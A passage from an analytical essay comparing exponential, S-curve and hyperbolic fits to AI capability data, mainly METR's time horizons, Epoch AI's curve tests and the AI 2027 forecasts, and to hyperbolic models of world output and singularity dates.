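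S-curves can also multiply. Better chips make every algorithm more useful and vice versa, so their combined effect is closer to a product than a sum. Logarithms turn products into sums, so each technology that raises capability tenfold adds a step of the same height to a log plot. The long-run trend looks like a straight line if the steps come at regular intervals, and it curves upwards if the intervals shrink.

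Someone who extends such a trend is therefore forecasting inventions that nobody has made yet. The trend may be a good guide if inventions have arrived regularly for a long time, or if the next technology already works in a laboratory. But a smooth curve alone doesn't show that a next technology exists. An upward bend may also come from one new technology growing quickly on top of older, slower ones, in which case the acceleration ends when that technology matures.

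### A sigmoid for AI time horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) applied this idea to AI in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They argued that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 models, each the best of its time, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint.

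An appendix to METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), points out that the early part of any logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential. Without evidence that the horizon is levelling off, it is therefore "essentially impossible" to predict when or whether it will, which is a reason to distrust such a date.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so Ge and colleagues' inflection date of early June 2025 implies a ceiling. On the task set METR used at the time, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109 minutes. The fitted curve must have been at about 100 minutes in early June, so its ceiling was about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

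METR (2026) had already reported a horizon above the ceiling on 29 January, eleven days before the date on the preprint. It listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, at 289 minutes on the old task set and 320 on a new one. This result alone was weak evidence against the ceiling, since the 95% confidence interval on the new task set ran from 170 to 729 minutes. But Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month as the preprint, had a horizon of 719 minutes, more than three times the ceiling. The new task set also raised the horizon of GPT-5, one of the 15 models, from 138 minutes to 214, so better measurement alone put it above the ceiling.

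**Fitting in minutes or in logarithms.** METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the sum of squared errors in minutes. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at 173 minutes, adds about 300 to that sum, while a 10% miss on the original GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes, adds 0.3. The last few models therefore determine the curve almost entirely.

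An example of this effect is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes and an inflection point on 6 June 2025 that passes through the 56 minutes METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. For GPT-4's release in March 2023, the curve gives about six seconds. That is about fifty times too low, but the error is only 5.3 minutes, which has little influence on a least-squares fit in minutes.

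The reason to use logarithms is that METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. The confidence interval is 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, about a factor of two either way for each. A single logistic curve has doubling times that lengthen from the start, but the horizon's doubling time on the old task set has shortened. It was 196 days over the whole record and 109 days since 2024.

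**The product of sigmoids.** Ge and colleagues had a second model that can accommodate this. They treated capability as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The base and reasoning terms each follow a logistic curve, weighted by γ₁ and γ₂. Before reasoning models exist, the bracket equals 1. As reasoning improves, the bracket grows and can lift the total just as the base model levels off. The fit put the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026, a year after the simple curve's.

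They also proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which capability is the product of n logistic curves, one for each technology, with evenly spaced inflection points. Each curve grows exponentially before its inflection point and is nearly constant afterwards. The product's growth rate is therefore proportional to the number of technologies still growing, which falls by one at each inflection point, from n to zero. The product rises exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last inflection point.

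The theorem is correct, but the plateau follows directly from the assumption that no technology arrives after the nth. The theorem doesn't give a date for the last inflection point. The simplified product also doesn't match the recent data, because its growth rate only falls. Reproducing the upward bend since 2024 requires the full model, in which reasoning has no effect until it arrives.

**The error table.** Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error on the same 15 models the curves were fitted to. They also tried the product model with exponentials and with splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomials). The table adds the square root of each error, which is the typical miss in minutes.

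| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Horizon in minutes | 27 | 5 |
| Product of sigmoids | Success on individual tasks | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithm of the horizon | 340 | 18 |
| Product of splines | Success on individual tasks | 512 | 23 |
| Product of exponentials | Success on individual tasks | 2,875 | 54 |

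The single sigmoid has by far the lowest error, but it is the only curve that was fitted by minimising the error in the table. The product of exponentials, in the bottom row, is almost the same as METR's exponential when γ₂ is close to zero. It could hardly do worse if both were fitted the same way, but its error is eight times that of METR's exponential. The table therefore mixes the effect of a curve's shape with the effect of how it was fitted. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison is not fair, that they tested no curve on new data, and that their product model has more parameters than METR's exponential.

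They also wrote that it is "impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone", and called continued exponential growth plausible. The version in the programme of ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, has a more confident title. *Position* states that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially", though its abstract still says the goal is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. Their evidence supports only the more modest claim.

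*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds the same ambiguity after fitting four curve shapes to METR's results, including one with a ceiling on ability. The four fit almost equally well, so the forecast depends mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand.

An uneven scale can also make steady growth look like an S-curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. A steadily improving series of models would move quickly through that range and then seem to slow down. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but a stretch like this in the scale could produce a fitted inflection point.

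### Knowing that a curve must flatten

Alexander's essay is a reply to the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. He agrees, but points out that the bend need not come just when someone is analysing the data. He lists three cases in which forecasters expected it too early. The United Nations kept predicting that birth rates would level off in countries where they went on falling. The *World Energy Outlook* kept predicting that solar growth would stall. His main example is Ge and colleagues' paper, because the next model after their analysis landed well above their curve.

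If we know nothing about the process behind a trend, he suggests using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. Under the version he uses, a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of s/(T + s) of ending within the next s years. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is 7, which gives a median of seven more years and a 2/9 (22%) chance of the trend ending within two years. He argues that anyone who expects an earlier end should offer a model of AI progress and explain where existing models go wrong.

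This is a good argument against the bare slogan, but the 22% depends heavily on when the trend is said to have started. Ge and colleagues think that growth since o1-preview comes from a new technology. If the trend started then, it was about 20 months old when Alexander wrote, and the same formula gives a 55% chance that it ends within two years. Lindy's law can't determine which starting date is right.

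His examples also can't show how often early predictions of a bend are wrong, because he chose predictions that had failed. In 1960, von Foerster and his colleagues forecast that the growth rate of the world's population would keep rising. It peaked three years later, so someone who had predicted a bend then would have been right almost at once.

The best answer to Alexander is to accept his demand for a model and look for a ceiling in the causes of growth. In his example of an epidemic, forecasters can estimate how fast the disease spreads and how many people remain to be infected. They can then base the ceiling on the number of people rather than on the bend in the curve, much as Fisher and Pry based theirs on the size of a market.

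AI progress depends partly on limited inputs. Suppose an industry spends half a percent of world output on computing and doubles that spending every year. After seven more years it would need 64% of world output. Lindy's law doesn't account for this limit, because it ignores whether a trend is using up its inputs. Such a limit gives a latest date for the end of one source of growth, though that growth could slow much sooner. Capability could keep rising after spending levels off if researchers find ways to get more from each unit of computing.

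## Testing rival curves on AI capability data

Forecasters who ask how fast AI will improve before the industry reaches the limit on its computing budgets mostly use METR's time horizon. They have fitted it with exponentials, double exponentials, hyperbolas and, as Ge and colleagues did, an S-curve. By January 2026 METR had measured 33 models on its original task set, and only 17 of them had set a record. With so few points, several of these curves pass close to every point, and their ranking depends heavily on how the analyst compares them.

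### How METR measures the time horizon

METR starts with a set of software tasks that a program can score automatically. The first set, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had 170 tasks. One of the easiest, picking out a shell script by its file name, takes a person three seconds, and one of the hardest, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes eight hours. METR paid skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, timed them, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no usable times.

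Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times. METR assumes that the probability of success on a task of length t is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It estimates h and β separately for each model. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which was four to six times shorter than h for the models in the 2025 paper. The slope of METR's line through log h against release date gives the doubling time. In 2025 it was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

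As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates enter only at the last step, so estimating each horizon does not force the series to grow exponentially.

### Making the comparison fair

Adding a parameter never makes the best fit worse, so the curve with the smallest error may simply be the most flexible. One way to account for this is to penalize each parameter. For a least-squares fit to n points with k parameters, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) is n ln(RSS/n) + 2k, where RSS is the sum of squared errors, and lower is better. With 12 AI models as data points, a third parameter has to cut RSS by about 15% to lower the AIC. The required cut is 19% under the Bayesian information criterion and about a third under the version of AIC corrected for small samples.

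These penalties assume that each point is independent evidence. METR's points are not, because every model attempts the same tasks. If the set contains unusually easy ten-minute tasks, all the models look better. METR therefore trusts the slope of its trend more than the horizon of any one model, since an error shared by all the points moves the line up or down without tilting it. Repeated attempts also add less evidence than their number suggests. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, a model would pass every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks, but the actual share is 83%.

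A shared error that grows with the horizon is more dangerous, because it bends the line. No penalty for parameters can detect that.

The other remedy is to test a curve on data not used to fit it. METR did something like this backward in time. It first measured models from 2023 and 2024 on longer tasks only, then wrote very short tasks to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which failed almost everything longer. The older models' results matched the trend from the newer ones within the margin of error.

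### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic fits in 2025

For its 2025 paper, METR fitted three curves to the time horizons of 12 record-setting models. The exponential explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while the straight line and the hyperbola fitted poorly. METR chose not to try a double exponential. That curve can match an ordinary exponential almost exactly, so it would fit at least as well, but METR thought that with so few models the extra parameter was more likely to cause overfitting than to improve the forecast.

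The hyperbola that fit poorly in METR's test must have been a restricted version. With a free exponent m, a hyperbola K/(t* − t)^m approaches an exponential as m and t* become large together, so it cannot fit worse than an exponential on the same scale. The simplest restricted version has m = 1, the shape of the 1960 population curve. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019 and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in April 2025, a 3,300-fold rise. A hyperbola with m = 1 through those two points becomes infinite less than a day after o3's release and gives GPT-4, in March 2023, a horizon of six seconds instead of about five minutes. METR was right to reject that curve, but it did not test the gentler hyperbolas that forecasters now use.

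In 2026, METR's web page for new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still cited this comparison as its reason for fitting an exponential. The comparison's data end in early 2025, and most of the evidence for acceleration came later.

### Doubling times and the edge of the task set

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The table gives the doubling time in days for models released since each date, with 95% confidence intervals where METR published them.

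| Models released since | Original task set | New task set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The 2019 figure for the new set still relies on the old measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Doubling times that fall from 196 days to 131 to 89 could reflect either super-exponential growth or a single change of pace in 2024, because the three periods overlap and all end with the same models. The choice of period also strongly affects forecasts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's 2025 summary of its results, found that fitting the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025 moved the forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier.

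Some of the acceleration also came from changing the tasks used to test the same AI systems. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 because the new tasks lowered the measured time horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's.

The newest models are close to the limit of what the tasks can measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged set "nearly saturated". The set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human completion times for only five of them and estimated the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

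In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted success curves. A penalty on steep curves had made every curve too shallow. This lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, which made the trend steeper. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes after the correction, shows that the last point on the curve can move for other reasons too. Under METR's formula, a strong model should pass nearly every very short task. If it fails a few, the fit flattens the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon. When METR's analyst replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were better.

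Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the figure to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 did so well on five research-engineering tasks. The analyst also fitted about a dozen alternative success curves and scored each on how well it predicted results for task families left out of the fit. The version with a single β for all models predicted best, and it puts Opus 4.6 at just over eight hours. METR's own confidence interval covers all these figures. But at four months per doubling, the gap between 12 hours and 8 amounts to about two months of progress, and it affects the last point far more than the earlier ones.

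The estimate of the overall doubling time is more robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort the slope. The data therefore support a doubling time of a few months quite well, but a test of curvature depends on the newest points, where the measurements are weakest.

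METR has since tried to extend the scale with new evaluations, presented on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these include much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

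### Epoch AI's eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most thorough comparison of curve shapes so far. It used four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics tests, and a similar index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure by least squares. The table translates them into growth of METR's horizon itself.

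| Curve fitted to the logarithm | Growth of the horizon | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | Exponential | No |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Two exponentials | No |
| Line with at most one break | One exponential, or two joined | No |
| Line plus a t ln t term | Growth rate rises with the logarithm of time | No |
| Quadratic | Growth rate rises steadily | No |
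| Power of time above 1 | Growth rate rises as a power of time | No |
| Exponential | Double exponential | No |
| Hyperbola | Faster than any ordinary hyperbola | Yes |

Epoch AI scored the curves with an expanding-window test, which imitates what a forecaster does. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, predicted the later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For METR's data, the earliest cutoff was January 2024. Epoch AI had chosen in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

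It then checked how firm the ranking was by dropping one observation at a time and scoring the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined a set of best performers. It ran the analysis on four versions of the data, including one with only record-setting models and one with all the main numbered releases, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

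Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. On those three, the pair of separate straight lines predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

WeirdML was the only one of the four measures that a single straight line fitted best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is unlike the work companies have recently trained models to do. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models on them directly. Epoch AI warns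 that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

A six-month test is good at detecting a change of pace but poor at telling rival accelerating curves apart. Suppose one quantity doubles every four months, and another also takes four months to double at first, but each later doubling takes 10% less time. After six months the second is only 3% ahead, far inside METR's margin of error. The successive test periods also all fall between 2024 and 2026, when one large change took place, so there are fewer independent tests than test periods. The test also guards only against overfitted parameters, not against choosing a curve's form with hindsight. Epoch AI included a split at reasoning models because people already knew by 2026 that those models had mattered.

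Epoch AI's list also doesn't include an ordinary hyperbola for the horizon. A hyperbola fitted to the logarithm is far more explosive, so a poor score for it would not be evidence against milder hyperbolas. The study does show that two exponentials, which have no singularity, describe the recent acceleration at least as well as anything on the list.

As with Nagy and colleagues' series on information technology, a third trend could follow the first two, and it may already have begun. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. He writes that on public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise, but that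 Anthropic's unreleased models make the trend look like a steeper line. Two breaks in three years suggest a curve that keeps steepening, but two is a very small number of breaks to judge from.

### A Bayesian test of four shapes

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses individual task results instead of the horizons calculated from them. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and assumes that ability follows one of four trends over time. A linear trend in ability means the horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic trend means super-exponential growth, a power law can mean growth faster or slower than exponential, and the fourth trend levels off.

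The analyst compared the four trends by leaving out some results, fitting each trend to the rest, and measuring how much probability it gave to the missing ones. The scores differed by about six points at most, which is close to a tie, but the forecasts differ much more. The table gives the average date at which each trend reaches two horizons, with 95% credible intervals. The 125-year horizon matters because the AI Futures Project's forecasts use a figure of that size for an AI that can automate coding.

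| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |

The trend that levels off almost never reaches either horizon. The linear trend implies a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate.

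Leaving out one result at a time is a weak test of a trend, because the model's results on the other tasks already reveal its ability. This mostly tests how well the analysis estimates missing results, and four curves that agree on past data will do that equally well. Epoch AI's forward-looking test is closer to the question here, which is how well a curve predicts future results.

The analyst also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity. A Bayesian fit starts with a prior, here the range of dates considered plausible before seeing the data, and updates it on the evidence. The range for the singularity date barely changed, so any date reported from that fit would have reflected the prior assumption. The data did contain some information about the curve's shape, since the fitted power law was super-exponential.

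METR staff replied in the comments, and one pointed out that the analysis had started with the newer task set, although the record goes back to GPT-2. This commenter guessed that an exponential or a slightly super-exponential power law would fit the whole period best. The analyst refit the four smooth curves to all the AI models, and their scores came within about three points of one another, although none fit the kink in 2024 well. The reanalysis therefore shows that the data cannot distinguish between these four curves. The analyst had seen that a broken line looked better but did not fit one, so the reanalysis leaves out the shape that did best in Epoch AI's study.

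The dispute about the 80% horizon was sharper. The post had claimed that METR overstated it about tenfold by describing a typical task of each length and ignoring the unusually hard ones. The METR commenters answered that their curve is fitted to every task at each length, so it already accounts for most of that variation, and the analyst accepted that the post had described the method wrongly. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's. He traced the difference to tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated, which add noise that the post had treated as real variation in difficulty. The analyst thought this would shift the forecast dates by no more than about a year.

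### AI 2027's shrinking doublings

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, made the super-exponential reading of METR's data famous. In the forecast behind it, Lifland and Jurkovic gave large weight to the curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4 months instead of their 4.5, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4/0.1 = 40 months.

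The table compares this curve with an exponential that keeps doubling every four months, both as multiples of the starting horizon.

| Months | Exponential | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 24 | 64 | 415 |
| 36 | 512 | 3.8 million |
| 40 | 1,024 | infinite |

The two curves take 17 months to differ by a factor of two, which is the usual size of METR's measurement error.

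Lifland and Jurkovic gave reasons to expect super-exponential growth besides the faster growth since 2024. For people, the step from one-month to two-month projects seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, so AI might also need fewer new skills for each later doubling. They also argued that an AI as capable as people would have an infinite horizon, but acknowledged that METR counts absolute success, and people's success also falls as tasks get longer, so the horizon might become very long without becoming infinite. METR's 2025 paper made the same argument without that caution, and concluded that the long-run trend would be faster than exponential if anyone built such an AI.

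These arguments support acceleration at some point, but none of them gives a figure of 10% or a reason for the cut to start now and stay constant.

titotal's critique in June 2025 pressed this point. He argued that the reasons were too thin for the weight the curve carried, that the curve matched METR's older data badly, and that a graph the AI 2027 team had circulated did not come from their model.

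The objection about older data is easy to check with later figures. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. If the next doubling takes four months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the curve puts GPT-2's two-second horizon in late 2015, more than three years before its release. If each doubling takes 5.5% less time instead, the curve passes through both models and comes within weeks of GPT-4. The remaining doublings then add up to 73 months, which moves the singularity from early 2029 to the end of 2031. The match with GPT-4 is weak confirmation, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points. But it shows that a mild hyperbola is compatible with the whole record, and that the record constrains the singularity's date only very loosely.

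The AI Futures Project accepted several of titotal's corrections but kept super-exponential growth as a possibility. Its replacement model, released in December 2025, ties each doubling to the resources going into AI development rather than to calendar time, and lets successive doublings become easier or harder. It also puts full automation of coding about three years later than the earlier model did, mainly because it predicts less help from AI before then.

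New data have not settled whether Lifland and Jurkovic's super-exponential curve predicts better than a plain exponential. METR's first estimate of an 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, was about 15 minutes. From there, Lifland and Jurkovic's curve, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, predicts 103 minutes for February 2026, and a plain exponential predicts 87. Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 70 minutes, so both predictions were too high. For the 50% horizon, starting from 60 minutes, the same curves predict 410 and 347 minutes. METR measured 719, so both were too low. On both horizons, each curve's error was larger than the difference between the two predictions.

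Evidence from ordinary work is less favourable to both. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with OpenAI's figures for tasks inside the company. The 80% horizon on those tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, so this is better evidence about how well the forecasts apply to real work than about the shape of the curve on METR's tasks.

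### Measuring the horizon against people

The 50% and 80% horizons measure AI models against fixed success rates that people themselves don't reach on long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with METR's human testers instead. The new horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls below the testers'. On the original task set, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, but its horizon relative to the testers was about 270 minutes.

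Hyperbolic growth has a clear rationale on this measure. Success falls with task length for both people and AI, but more slowly for people. As the two slopes converge, the crossing point moves to longer tasks. Once the slopes are equal, a model that is better at short tasks is better at every length, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. METR's 50% horizon can become infinite only if success stops falling with length, which looks much harder. Consistent with this, the post found that a hyperbola scored better on AIC for the human-relative horizon and an exponential scored better for METR's. It judged AI 2027's claim about METR's own measure not yet well supported. The result was sensitive to which models were included in the fit.

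The same arithmetic makes the measure unstable when the two slopes are nearly equal. The crossing point depends on one divided by the difference between them, so a tiny error in either slope then has an enormous effect. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5, released days later, had one of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. METR doubts that its testers had enough incentive to persist with long tasks. If stronger testers would have finished half of the 16-hour tasks, rather than the 22% implied by the human curve, Opus 4.5's horizon drops to 36 minutes.

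A singularity of this kind can also occur without any acceleration in the AI. Even if the slope of a model's success curve improved by the same small amount every year, the human-relative horizon would become infinite when that slope matched the human slope.

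## Estimating a singularity date and its error from world output

Economic history provides a much longer record than AI does for estimating a singularity date. Hyperbolic fits to gross world product (GWP) have predicted infinite output in 2004, 2047 and about 2052. These dates span about 48 years even though the fits use heavily overlapping data, and researchers who stated an error put it at ten years or less.

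### The trade-off between date and exponent

The time left before a singularity is 1/((r − 1)g). Recent data determine the growth rate g fairly well, but they can't determine the date without r. With output growing at 4% a year, the singularity could be 25 years away if r = 2, 50 if r = 1.5, or 100 if r = 1.25.

Only older data can separate these cases. A century earlier, the three curves would have been growing at 0.8%, 1.3% and 2% a year. The estimated date therefore depends heavily on growth rates from the centuries with the poorest data.

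### Johansen and Sornette's oscillating curve

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette ran into this problem in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), which covers world population, world output and six stock-market indices. They fitted a power law, (t* − t)^z, where z = −1/(r − 1). When they estimated t* as part of the fit, many solutions matched the data almost equally well. They then fixed t* by hand and measured the slope z on a log-log plot. For the S&P stock index, the slope was −1.10 with t* at 2040, −1.25 at 2050 and −1.40 at 2060. This method gives a unique slope for each date, but the date is assumed rather than estimated from the data.

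To pin the date down, they added a wave to the power law:

N = a + (t* − t)^z × [b + c cos(ω ln(t* − t) + φ)].

The cosine depends on the logarithm of the time remaining, so the waves get shorter as t* approaches. With ω at 6.3, each lasts about 37% as long as the one before. Johansen and Sornette took the idea from physics, where these waves accompany some real singularities, such as the fracture of materials under stress. They expected the waves to account for much of the scatter of population data around the curve.

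Adding the wave raised the number of fitted parameters from four to seven, for a population series of 19 points. It cut the typical misfit by nearly three quarters and moved t* from 2078 to 2056. A second, worse-fitting solution put t* at 2079. Johansen and Sornette argued that only the date, the exponent and the frequency have physical meaning, but the fit adjusts all seven parameters. The series covers only about three and a half waves, and the first, from year 0 to about 1300, contains three data points. Population estimates also change smoothly between dates, so a slow drift above and below the curve can look like a wave.

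The estimate of 2052 ± 10 comes from refitting the population curve after dropping or adding points at either end. Seven of the eight versions gave dates between 2043 and 2062, but they share most of their data, so their agreement is weak evidence about the size of the true error. The dates also moved later as the data became more recent. Data ending in 1970 gave 2034, data ending in 1980 or 1990 gave 2043, data ending in 1998 gave 2056, and adding a point from late 1999 gave 2062. In each case, the predicted singularity fell 53 to 64 years after the last data point.

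The growth rate of the world's population peaked around 1970, which seems to count against the approach. Johansen and Sornette replied that real singularities are never perfectly sharp. For example, a coin spinning on a table turns faster as it settles, until friction stops it. They read the slowdown as a sign that the transition to a new regime had begun, some 80 years before t*, or 4% of the period they studied. This is possible, but continued acceleration would also have fitted their theory. If the transition did begin in 1970, later data no longer follow the curve and shouldn't be used to date the singularity. Data ending in 1970 put the singularity in 2034, the one result they treated as an outlier.

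They were also impressed that population, output and stock prices all pointed to about the same date. For output, however, they showed only that 2040, 2050 and 2060 all fitted satisfactorily. They also fitted the power law to population itself but to the logarithm of output. If output is proportional to some power of population, as in their own growth theory, the logarithm of output can't follow this power law when population does. The two fits therefore describe economies that behave differently, so the shared date is weak evidence of a shared cause.

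Fits to the Dow Jones index show that a good fit may barely constrain the singularity date. A longer formula fitted to 210 years of monthly prices gave five solutions that met the fitting conditions, with singularities in 2053, 2046, 2067, 2009 and 2007. The misfits of the 2053 and 2046 solutions differed by about 0.01%. The 2053 curve put the index at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in late 2021 and above 40,000 in 2024, so the curve was a few years early. Reaching 100,000 in 2026 would have required the index to grow two-and-a-half-fold from its 2024 level of 40,000.

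### Hanson's growth modes

Output may instead have grown exponentially at a few different rates, one after another. Robin Hanson tested this in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He used DeLong's series of world output, with different estimates for the period before 10,000 BC, for a total of 54 data points from two million BC to 2000. The best-fitting hyperbola became infinite in 2004 and missed the data by 10% on average, while a sum of four exponentials missed by 1.8%.

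One of the four exponentials, with a doubling time of 58 years, seemed only to smooth the start of the industrial age. Hanson therefore tried a formula that blends an old mode x with a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). This is a plain sum when a = 1. The switch is sudden when a is large and very slow when a is near zero. Three exponentials blended this way missed by 1.7%, with a = 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry.

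| Mode | Doubling time (sum) | Became largest (sum) | Doubling time (blend) | Became largest (blend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions have eight parameters, compared with three for the hyperbola. The better fit would easily justify the extra five if the 54 points were independent, but the points are not independent, because many early values come from the same few population estimates and deviations last for centuries.

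Hanson then estimated the growth rate and arrival date of a further mode, assuming that the next switch would resemble the earlier ones. In the blended version, each new mode grew well over a hundred times faster than the last. Applying the past speed-ups to industry's doubling time of 6.3 years gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. He thought this remarkably precise, but it rests on only three precedents, one of which is the step from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming had, the new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. The four-exponential version gives arrival dates of 1963, 2032 or 2066, or 2162 if the growth of animal brains counts as a mode.

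His figures changed as he revised the model. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he expected a faster mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In the final version of the paper, the new mode appears within a century and has a doubling time measured in days, though he describes this in the abstract as only weakly suggested. Later, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he gave a doubling time of about a month.

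Data since 2000 provide a partial test of the blended version. In that version, the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode in 2020, when growth is the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5% a year. On that path, output would have multiplied by about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. DeLong's allowance for new goods adds about 0.7% a year to growth in the series Hanson used, but including it raises the increase only to about 2.3-fold. So the best-fitting model also overestimated later growth, though by much less than a hyperbola that became infinite in 2004.

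### Roodman's random growth model

Shocks to world output persist, as Farmer and Lafond assumed shocks to technology costs do. If a plague kills a third of the population, output stays low for generations, and several estimates in a row fall below the curve. An ordinary fit is based on the assumption that these deviations are independent, so the calculated error in the singularity date is too small.

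Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built the shocks into the growth process. His equation, written with the feedback exponent r, is

dY = (sY^r + δY) dt + σ√(Y · Y^r) dW.

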